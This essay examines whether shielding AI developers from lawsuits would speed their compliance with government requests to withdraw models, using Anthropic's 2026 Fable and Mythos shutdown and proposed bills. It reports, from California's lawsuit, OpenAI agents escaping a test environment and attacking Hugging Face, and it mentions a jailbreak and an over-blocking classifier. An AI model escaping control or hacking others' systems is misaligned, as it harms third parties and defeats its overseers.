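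This history makes Anthropic a poor guide to how other developers would behave. A company that suspects officials are looking for a way to punish it is more likely to refuse a vague request. But it also has more to lose by defying an order, because officials have already shown that they will act against the company.

### Why Anthropic obeyed the order

Lutnick warned in the letter that non-compliance could bring criminal and civil penalties. Under the export-control act of 2018, a wilful violation can mean up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the department counted each foreign user as one violation, 100,000 users would expose the company to up to $30 billion in penalties. The department would be very unlikely to demand that much, but the pro-rata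 refund in the earlier example was only $49 million.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It had filed confidentially for a listing earlier in June, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. A 1% fall in that value would have erased almost $10 billion, and openly defying a national security order would have made it hard to sell shares at all. Kahn thought the controls themselves might make investors less enthusiastic.

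With penalties and a share sale at stake, Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed even if every business customer had threatened to sue. Its speed that evening is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a request it could lawfully refuse.

The order named only foreign nationals, but Anthropic also cut off Americans. If those Americans make claims, Anthropic has to rely on its contracts rather than the order.

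A remark by Lutnick could help Anthropic. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes, Amodei told him that evening, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point". If a witness confirmed the exchange in court, Anthropic could argue that the government had intended a complete shutdown. But a customer's lawyer would answer that the letter defined the company's legal duty, and that a cabinet secretary's comment by phone did not expand it.

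The department's partial easing of its restrictions on June 26 did little to strengthen the American customers' case. According to Mayer Brown, the department's second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could therefore serve those partners without checking anyone's nationality. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the model most customers were waiting for.

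### What customers lost and what Anthropic offered

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. They lost access to it for about 18 days but could still use the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them. The shutdown was probably an annoyance for many subscribers.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two systems while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the technology. The UK asked for an exemption but did not get one. Officials who want a model switched off to protect hospitals therefore need to find out which hospitals are using it.

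Anthropic apologised to its customers, but there is little evidence that it offered them money. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) reported that subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14 could get a prorated refund if they cancelled by June 20. If the report is accurate, the offer was for people who had probably paid more to get Fable. Someone who had subscribed in May would have received nothing, but would not have paid for Fable either.

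Subscribers received some free use of Fable after it came back, but not as compensation. Anthropic at first included the model in paid plans only until July 7, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance, and planned to charge extra after that. It extended the date to July 12 after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026). The offer eventually ran until July 19. Anthropic then gave subscribers on some plans one-time credits to ease the move to paying by use, according to its *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026).

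Anthropic restored Fable first on its own services and promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", without giving a date. Customers who bought it through those cloud companies may therefore have still been without the model after the government's order ended, and neither the cloud company nor Anthropic could easily blame the order for the extra days.

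The model also returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A software company could claim that the restored product was less useful than the one it had lost, and a shield that covered only the outage would not defeat that claim.

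Anthropic's biggest loss may have been future business. Alex Stamos, a security expert who helped organise the experts' letter, told *The Verge* that companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers and preparing to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A liability shield could not have prevented that loss, because customers who worry that a government can switch off their supplier can leave without suing anyone.

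### A customer sues the government

The best-documented lawsuit over the withdrawal was against the federal government, not Anthropic. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, filed it in Washington on June 23. The company had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the directive aside.

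Legion also claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It could have tried to enforce such a right against Anthropic, but the standard terms promise very little. A win would have brought it money months or years later, but it needed the model, and only the government could lift the order.

Legion would have had trouble getting a ruling. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. thezvi thought Anthropic would probably win a challenge of its own if a judge reached the merits, but he doubted that one would. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". One problem, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, is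 that the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone is not a "release" of technology.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case ended before any court could decide it, so nobody knows whether the directive was valid. A developer that receives a similar letter will face the same doubt.

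Anthropic also lost a chance to learn whether the emergency economic powers act protected it. Legion alleged that the department had exceeded its authority under several laws, including that act, so a judge might have decided whether the directive was based on it.

Subscribers brought a class action against Anthropic in the week of the withdrawal, but it concerned usage limits, not the shutdown.

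Legion could not have recovered its losses from the government in that suit either, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not let courts award damages. Apart from any refunds, customers bore the cost of the withdrawal. They would have borne it under an immunity too, which suggests that when the government issues an order, the standard contracts already give companies much of the protection a shield would.

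### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington the weekend after the shutdown. The first talks ended in an impasse, but the two sides reached an agreement within two weeks. Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). He wrote that he was doing so because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

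After that warning, an official who asks Anthropic to withdraw a model no longer needs to mention a penalty, because both sides know that the department has used its power once and reserved the right to use it again. In a contract dispute, Anthropic could point to Lutnick's letter and argue, as McDonnell Douglas did when it delivered airliners late, that the government had coerced it without a formal order. The argument would be weaker if a court had already ruled that the department had no power over remote access to a model.

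*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic publicly supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent procedure. It said the June directive did not meet that standard.

### Requests that developers accepted

Anthropic had agreed to a smaller request a few weeks earlier. Officials asked it to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and it did so quickly, a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan. Other news accounts suggest the company was SK Telecom of South Korea, which officials suspected of links to China. SK Telecom said the suspicion had no basis.

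This is the nearest public example of what a shield for requests would cover. A developer took a model away from an organisation that was already using it, and did so without delay, apparently without an order and certainly without a purpose-made shield. But only one customer lost access, and it belonged to a restricted programme whose members knew the government was involved in choosing them. Withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people costs far more, even if nobody sues.

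It is hard to tell why Anthropic accepted the first request and resisted the second. Complying cost much less the first time. Anthropic may also have found a warning about one customer's foreign links more believable than one about a jailbreak it had examined itself. Either reason would explain the difference, even if Anthropic had no fear of lawsuits.

OpenAI accepted a broader request on June 26, two weeks after the Anthropic directive. It had shown the government its new GPT-5.6 models before launch. At the government's request, it delayed the public launch and first released the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

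OpenAI was under no order, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. A person familiar with the Anthropic case had told Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House. OpenAI's decision is therefore good evidence that an informal request can work when a company believes an order may follow.

The delay of GPT-5.6 is much weaker evidence about lawsuits. Members of the public did not yet have the model, so they lost nothing they had been using. A customer would have needed a contract promising the model by a particular date to sue. OpenAI mostly risked losing sales to competitors during the delay, and a liability shield would not have replaced those sales.

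If confirmed, the National Security Agency's reported request in December 2026 to pause research on breaking encryption would be a clearer case. A company that refused could not cite its customer contracts as the reason, so officials would learn whether it objected to the request itself.

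## Whether fear of lawsuits would delay compliance

Anthropic cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos when officials asked, and it kept Fable running when they asked it to stop. It had reasons for both decisions unrelated to lawsuits. Another developer might still hesitate to comply for fear of being sued. The effect of that fear would depend on how large the legal costs are compared with everything else the developer could lose.

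### What complying and waiting would cost

A developer that receives a request can switch the model off now or leave it running. Five expected costs matter, where an expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability:

- L is the legal liability from switching off, including lawyers' fees.
- R is the revenue lost by switching off, including from customers who never return.
- H is the liability for harm the model does while it stays on.
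- P is the cost of official penalties, including any retaliation for refusing.
- B is the business lost if the public learns that the company ignored a warning.

Complying at once is cheaper if:

L + R < H + P + B

A perfect shield reduces L to zero and does not change the other four costs. It changes the developer's decision only if the cost of waiting (H + P + B) is between R and L + R. If waiting costs less than R, the developer leaves the model on even with a shield, and if it costs more than L + R, the developer switches the model off even without one.

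R can be very large. In May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. That is about $129 million a day across all its products. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Four days after the June shutdown, Fortune (2026) wrote that investors had to consider whether Anthropic's valuation fully reflected the government's willingness to switch off its main product overnight.

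Two invented cases illustrate the comparison. In both, the model earns $1 billion a year, half from prepaid contracts and half from pay-as-you-go customers, and the shutdown would last 18 days. The developer would lose about $25 million in usage fees and another $50 million from customers who leave for good, so R is $75 million. Prepaid customers would ask for about $25 million back. Because the government only made a request, the developer gives them a 40% chance of winning, which makes its expected loss $10 million. Legal fees add $5 million, so L is $15 million.

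In the vague case, an official calls the developer about "security concerns" but gives no details and names no statute. The developer's engineers find nothing wrong. The developer estimates a 1% chance of owing $500 million for an attack and a 10% chance that officials retaliate at a cost of $200 million.

In the documented case, the official sends logs of criminals using the model against named hospitals. The company now estimates a 30% chance of owing $1 billion and a 50% chance of the same $200 million retaliation.

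| Expected cost, in millions | Vague request | Documented request |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability from switching off (L) | $15 | $15 |
| Lost revenue (R) | $75 | $75 |
| **Total cost of complying** | **$90** | **$90** |
| Total with a perfect shield | $75 | $75 |
| Liability for harm (H) | $5 | $300 |
| Official penalties (P) | $20 | $100 |
| Lost reputation (B) | $5 | $50 |
| **Total cost of leaving the model on** | **$30** | **$450** |
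| Decision without a shield | Leave on | Switch off |
| Decision with a shield | Leave on | Switch off |

The shield does not change the decision in either case. In the vague case, the lost revenue alone outweighs the cost of waiting, so the shield would make no difference whatever the value of L. In the documented case, the developer would refuse only if L exceeded $375 million. Ordinary contract claims are unlikely to reach that, but the $444 million in treble damages from the earlier joint-withdrawal example could if the developer was almost certain to lose.

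However, a shield can change how quickly the developer complies. Suppose the official says that a formal order will arrive in the morning. Waiting for it would save the developer money, because its contracts let it stop service when the law requires it. Call that saving S, the expected liability for each extra hour of harm h, and the revenue the model earns each hour r. If h is greater than r, waiting pays as long as the order arrives within this many hours:

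S ÷ (h − r)

In the documented case, an order would remove the $10 million of expected refunds but not the legal fees, so S is $10 million. Averaged over 18 days, h is about $694,000 an hour and r is about $57,000. Dividing S by h − r gives roughly 16 hours, so the developer would save money by leaving the model on overnight. A shield that covered requests would reduce S to zero and remove the legal reason to wait. In the vague case, h is about $12,000 an hour, which is less than the model earns, so the developer gains by waiting as long as it can.

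The shield would therefore save some hours in the documented case and no time in the vague one. Those hours could matter a great deal to the hospitals. H includes only the damages a court would make the developer pay, and patients could suffer far more harm than that.

The best objection to this arithmetic is that company lawyers don't think this way. A lawyer who approves a shutdown may have to answer for the lawsuit that follows, while nobody may ever trace an attack to one night's delay. The lawyer may also plan for the worst case instead of the average one. Treating the missing order as a $100 million problem would raise the break-even wait from 16 hours to six and a half days. But the lapses in legal protection in 2008 and 2025 caused short delays or had no detectable effect, which suggests that most lawyers are not that cautious.

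### Where the hours go

Before a company considers its customers' claims, it has to check that the caller is really an official. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that hackers posing as police had sent Apple and Meta fake emergency requests the year before, and that both companies had handed over user data. A fake shutdown request would be an easy way to sabotage a competitor, so a sensible company calls back on a number it already has.

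Its lawyers then ask whether the company has to comply. In a guide to government investigations, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb advises companies to consider the purpose of the investigation, whether to negotiate its scope, which documents to keep and what the law stops them from disclosing. The firm also warns that officials sometimes follow a voluntary request with a compulsory one if the response does not satisfy them. A lawyer facing a shutdown request would ask much the same questions and also read the customer contracts.

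Meanwhile, engineers have to find out whether they can block the attackers without cutting off everyone else, and whether hospitals can switch to an older model.

A chief executive can often withdraw a product without a board vote, but might want one before switching off the company's best model. Delaware law lets directors meet by telephone, or approve a decision by email if they all agree, so a vote could take less than an hour if the directors can be reached quickly. They also have a personal reason to act quickly, because shareholders may sue them for neglecting safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge let such a suit proceed against Boeing's directors, partly because the board had ignored the warning of the first 737 MAX crash. The directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

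A shield would shorten only the review of customers' claims. It could add a step, because the lawyer would have to check that the request met the statute's conditions. If the statute required a particular official's signature, the developer might wait for that signature just as it would have waited for an order.

### Asking for an order

Companies and professionals willing to help the government often ask it to compel them, for example with what lawyers call a "friendly subpoena". The encyclopedia article *Writ to compel testimony or the yielding of evidence* defines this as a subpoena for someone who might cooperate willingly but has a legal or professional duty that only a subpoena can override. A developer with a contractual duty to its customers is in a similar position.

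The phone companies provide the best-documented example. In 2009 the NSA's inspector general drafted a classified history of the warrantless surveillance programme, and the draft later leaked. According to the draft, one company became uneasy about supplying call records on the president's authority alone after the *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. The Justice Department considered the arrangement lawful, but the company preferred a court order. The surveillance court issued one in May 2006, and the company apparently kept supplying records in the meantime.

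The same draft contains rare direct evidence that fear of liability can lead a company to refuse. One company the NSA approached in the programme's early years declined because of "corporate liability concerns". Another wanted an outside lawyer's opinion, and the NSA dropped its request because it did not want to tell anyone else about the programme. But both companies risked statutory damages for every customer, which a developer would not face for an outage.

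Banks face a related problem when investigators want them to keep a suspicious account open so that the investigators can watch the money. This sometimes happens with accounts that a bank might otherwise close to protect itself. In 2007 the Treasury's financial crimes office advised banks to get such requests in writing, from a supervisor or a prosecutor, with an end date, but left the decision to the bank. Congress has since protected banks that honour a written request from penalties under the money-laundering rules. The protection requires a written request but not an order, and a similar arrangement could work for AI developers.

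A legal order can also come after a company has complied. Between 2003 and 2006 the FBI sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", which asked for customers' records at once because of an emergency. In many of them, the FBI claimed that prosecutors were already preparing subpoenas. The companies handed over the records without waiting for the subpoenas. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that there was often no emergency and that nobody had asked for the subpoenas. The FBI later issued blanket demands to cover records it already had.

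So a company that wants legal protection can still comply immediately, as long as it trusts the official to issue the order later. The letters also show why it should be careful about relying on that promise. If the official forgets to issue the order, or never had the power to, a developer that has switched off its model has no order to show its customers.

In June 2026 Anthropic received a written order less than four and a half hours after the 1 p.m. call, so even a developer that waited for a written order before complying might not have delayed for long.

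The delay could be longer if no agency clearly has the power to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the government suspend an AI system's operations or order a complete shutdown, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Officials could then make the request and issue the order in the same call.

### Liability for leaving the model on

A developer that ignores a well-founded request may face larger claims than one that complies. The patients or hospitals would probably sue for negligence, and the developer would reply that criminals carried out the attack. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's supreme court held that people generally have no duty to protect others from a third party's wrongdoing unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. But the court distinguished defendants who helped create the danger, and the plaintiffs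 would argue that the model gave the criminals an ability they otherwise lacked.

Liability also depends on whether the government requests a recall or orders one. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability, a seller can be liable for failing to recall a product if the government ordered the recall under a statute, or if the seller began a recall and carried it out carelessly. A government request alone does not create that liability. California's standard jury instructions are stricter, and allow a jury to find a manufacturer negligent if a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled the product in the same circumstances. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, but a developer that fails to recall a model has less excuse than a carmaker, because it runs the model on computers it controls.

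The official's call could also support punitive damages, because it would prove that the developer knew of the danger. California allows these damages when a defendant consciously disregards other people's safety. Insurers in California generally cannot pay them, so the company would have to pay them itself.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an example of what a state might claim. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face involving about 700 of OpenAI's agents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that it misled the public about its safeguards.

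The state relies on two laws. One prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other lets officials sue to end a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with a whole community's rights. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants restitution, court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of the business practices law.

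The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. At $2,500 per incident for each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000. If a court instead counted each of one million misled Californians as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted individual misleading communications. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, calculated on that basis.

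OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's usual standard of care, although courts can find a whole industry careless.

The case concerns experimental models, and no official had asked OpenAI to withdraw anything. But its legal theory would apply fairly well to a developer that refused such a request. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later, whereas a developer already contacted by an official could not claim that it didn't know about the problem.

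A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Yuqing Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

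To make developers' liability clearer, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Under the plan Hawley announced, developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so a developer that kept selling an unchanged model after an official's warning would be easier to sue.

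Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that criminal hacking laws may be hard to apply because they often require intent, a standard written for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let federal and state attorneys general and private parties bring product-liability claims against AI developers, including for defective design and failure to warn.

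The senators argue that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In the cost comparison, these bills would raise H and P, so they could speed up compliance without a shield. But most of the Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China, and Hawley's position also conflicts with the president's.

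Stricter liability could also make developers more hesitant to withdraw a model, because doing so may look like an admission that it was defective. California generally does not let plaintiffs use a later safety measure to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court allowed such evidence in a strict liability case. Federal courts exclude it in both kinds of case, and Congress could extend that rule to state courts for emergency withdrawals.

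### Which lawsuits would cause the most delay

Antitrust claims are the most likely to cause a long delay, but only if the official wants several developers to act together. A government request is no defence to treble damages, so a lawyer who hears about a group call might tell the company not to join. That could delay compliance by days while officials prepare separate orders.

The best argument against putting antitrust first is that officials can avoid the problem by calling each developer separately. Contract claims are more likely than antitrust claims to delay a developer that acts alone.

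Contract claims come second because they could arise whenever a developer withdraws a model with paying customers, and because an order protects the developer much more than a request does. A lawyer therefore has reason to wait for an order, but the sums are modest and justify a delay of hours rather than weeks. Customers may also have more urgent things to do than sue the developer. Legion LegalTech sued the government instead, and said in its complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained" (The Next Web, 2026).

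Amazon's treatment of WikiLeaks in 2010 also suggests that a company with broad contract terms need not delay. While WikiLeaks was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, Amazon stopped hosting its site about a day after a senator's staff asked about it. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason and said WikiLeaks had broken the terms of service.

Valitor, an Icelandic payment processor, also cut off WikiLeaks, by ending its contract with DataCell, which collected donations for the organisation. Iceland's supreme court ruled in 2013 that Valitor had no right to do so, and in 2019 a lower court ordered it to pay about 1.2 billion krónur (roughly $10 million). This case is the strongest evidence for taking contract claims more seriously. AI developers' standard terms would block much of a similar claim, but a large customer that had negotiated better terms could recover a large sum.

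Consumer claims are the least likely to cause delay, because the sums are tiny and the claims can be resolved later. A state attorney general is a bigger threat, because the law California is using against OpenAI also covers misleading advertisements for a model that is about to be withdrawn. At $2,500 per misled subscriber, penalties for ten million subscribers would in theory total $25 billion, but the state would have to show that the developer misled them. The developer can reduce that risk by suspending advertisements and new sales as soon as the official calls, which doesn't require keeping the model running.

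## How a shield for AI withdrawals could be written, and the case against one

When an official's evidence is good, a shield would save a few hours at best, so it is worth having only if it doesn't make bad requests easier, which depends on its wording. Legislators would be starting almost from scratch, because none of the best-known AI bills of 2025 and 2026 appears to protect a developer that withdraws a model at the government's request.

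### What legislators have proposed

Several bills would protect AI companies from lawsuits over models that are running. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit suits over catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). It would not protect companies that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from claims over their software's mistakes if they disclosed how it works (The Independent, *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, 2025). California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, offered legal protection to companies that joined voluntary outside testing, and Axios' *Bill spotlight*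 (2025) describes plans to revive it.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would give immunity to auditors who check AI models. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists no such protection for a developer that withdraws a model. The bill by Senators Schiff and Banks comes closer to protecting withdrawals, but it covers cooperation between developers and does not clearly apply to models already in use.

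Two House bills from July 2026 would let the government order a shutdown. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) summarised the FRONTIER Act, which she sponsors with Jay Obernolte.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The homeland security secretary | The commerce secretary |
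| What allows it | An incident that has already happened, such as unintended behaviour that kills 10 people or costs $100 million, or a loss of control | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
| How the developer can object | A petition within 48 hours, which does not pause the order, or an appeal to a federal court within 60 days | A fast hearing at which the government must justify the order, then the courts |
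| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has no clause protecting a developer that obeys. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary that describes the FRONTIER Act's order power in some detail, mentions no such clause in that bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

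In mid-September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

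The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 may be a better model for the drafting, though it addresses a different subject. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed it as the only enacted law by early August. The Act requires websites to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a request from the person shown, if that person did not consent to their publication. A website that removes an image in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Although the request comes from a private person, Congress faced the same problem of getting a company to take something down before anyone can check the facts.

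### Who can trigger the protection

The phone companies wanted assurance that their help was lawful because wiretapping without authority is a crime, but a developer can normally switch off its own product without breaking any criminal law. The developer mainly needs proof that the government asked, and its customers need to know why. The request should therefore name the model, the restriction and the facts behind it. A statement that the request had been found lawful would add little.

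Letting any federal agent trigger the shield would be fastest, because the investigator who spotted the attack could call the developer directly. But the FBI's exigent letters show how freely officials use emergency powers that put no burden on them. Requiring approval from a cabinet secretary or deputy can still be quick. In June 2026, officials got the commerce secretary's signature within an afternoon.

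The statute should also name one department to sign requests, so that officials cannot search for one that is willing. Homeland Security contains the federal cybersecurity agency and would probably hear about an attack first. Commerce has more experience testing models, so it is the better choice if the dispute is likely to be about what a model can do.

If protection began only with a signed document, the developer would have a new reason to wait. Protection could instead begin with an oral request, to be confirmed in writing within 24 hours, much as under the emergency wiretap rule. If the confirmation never arrives, the developer should keep its protection for those 24 hours and be free to switch the model back on. The developer could check that the caller is genuine by using a published telephone number.

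### Which actions it covers

A shield that covered only complete shutdowns would encourage developers to shut down completely. The US House of Representatives' kill-switch bill lists milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, suspending particular accounts, or moving dependent services to an earlier version. A shield should cover all of these.

The shield should also cover a shutdown that goes somewhat further than the government requested. Anthropic cut off everyone in June 2026 because it could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans. A developer in that position needs protection for the wider shutdown at first, but open-ended protection would remove any reason to build a filter that separates the two groups. A limit of 72 hours might be a sensible compromise.

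Software companies and cloud resellers need the same protection as the developer. Otherwise a software company whose product failed that night would have to pay its customers and could recover nothing from the developer.

The shield would be better without protection for joint action. To protect it, Congress would have to give up treble damages, its main deterrent to cartels, just so that officials could call developers as a group, when they can usually call each one separately. A smaller change would be to provide in the statute that several developers' receipt of the same request is not evidence that they agreed with each other, which would remove much of the lawyers' worry.

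### What the developer has to believe

Congress could require nothing of the company, as in 2008, or it could require the developer to have reasonably believed that the threat was real. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes the stricter approach to developers' reports on their models, excusing a wrong statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

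A reasonable-belief test would work badly here because it would penalise the developers that know the most. Anthropic had examined the jailbreak and thought it harmless. If it had complied anyway out of caution, a customer could have used the Anthropic engineers' report to show that the company did not believe in the threat, whereas a company that had not investigated would have faced less legal risk.

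It would be better to deny protection only to a developer that knew the official's stated facts were false. A company with doubts could then comply first and argue afterwards, but it could still be held liable if it went along with an obvious fabrication.

### Which lawsuits it blocks

Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network on Monday. The developer withdraws the model on Tuesday night at an official's request, and a clinic's scheduling software stops working on Wednesday as a result. A shield could block the clinic's claim for money it lost because of the withdrawal. The hospital should still be able to sue over the losses the model caused, exactly as if the official had made no request.

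Whether the shield applies should depend on what caused the harm, not when it happened. If the criminals left malicious code behind on Monday and it destroys the hospital's files on Thursday, the model helped cause the damage even though it has been off for two days. A bank whose security software ran on the withdrawn model, however, might suffer a break-in on Thursday because the software was down, and the withdrawal would have caused that loss.

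A statute that blocked claims "relating to" a withdrawal would blur this distinction, because the developer could argue that Monday's attack relates to the withdrawal it prompted. It would be much safer to block claims for "loss caused by the model's unavailability". A hospital that suffered both kinds of loss would then recover only what it could trace to the attack. Experts would argue about the split, but courts routinely divide damages between causes.

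Some claims over the withdrawal itself should also survive. Customers should get a refund for the missing days, which would cost the company little and be easy to calculate. Investors' claims should survive because they concern what the company told them. Claims for death or injury are harder to settle. A developer that could have moved hospitals to an older model in ten minutes and didn't bother should not escape liability, but the ordinary negligence standard would invite courts to second-guess every hurried decision. Requiring gross negligence is a reasonable middle position.

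### How long it lasts and who checks it

The shield should cover a developer for two weeks after a request. That would be enough time for officials to obtain a formal order, if a statute provides for one, or for the developer to decide whether to keep the model off at its own risk. Claims over what the developer did during those two weeks should stay blocked permanently. The statute could expire after five years so that Congress has to review how officials used it, as long as withdrawals made before then remain protected.

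When a customer sues the developer, the court should check that the request was genuine, that the developer did what the request asked for, and that no exception applies. It should not ask whether the emergency was real, because a developer can't rely on a shield that stops applying if the official's intelligence proves wrong.

Somebody should still ask that question, and the customer has the best reason to. Export-control law would have made it hard for Legion LegalTech to do so. The kill-switch bill lets only the developer petition or appeal, which doesn't help customers much if the developer has decided to keep officials happy. A shield could let any affected customer ask a federal judge to end the protection from then on, and the government would have to justify its request.

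Officials will object to publishing requests because the details may help attackers. That is a good reason to delay publication and remove technical details, but not to keep the request secret permanently. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, wants officials to disclose their communications with AI companies while protecting classified and private information. The JAWBONE Act, a Senate bill against government pressure on speech, would make agencies send some of those communications to Congress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*.

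### A sample clause

Put together, these choices might produce something like this:

1. A court shall dismiss a claim for loss caused by an AI model's unavailability if the developer restricted the model in response to a qualifying request. The same protection applies to companies that resell the model or build on it.
2. A request qualifies if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Commerce makes it and, within 24 hours, signs a document that names the model and the restriction, states facts showing a threat to life or critical infrastructure, and explains whether other available models pose the same threat. A developer that relied on an oral request is protected for the first 24 hours even if no document follows.
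3. Protection covers the requested restriction for 14 days, and any wider restriction needed to carry it out for 72 hours.
4. A developer that knew the stated facts were false has no protection.
5. This section does not bar claims for harm that the model caused or helped to cause, refunds for the days lost, claims for death or injury from gross negligence in carrying out the restriction, or claims under securities or antitrust law.
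6. Any affected customer may ask a federal district court to end the protection, and the government must then justify the request.
7. The Secretary shall send the document to Congress within seven days and publish it within 30, removing only what would help an attacker or reveal classified information.

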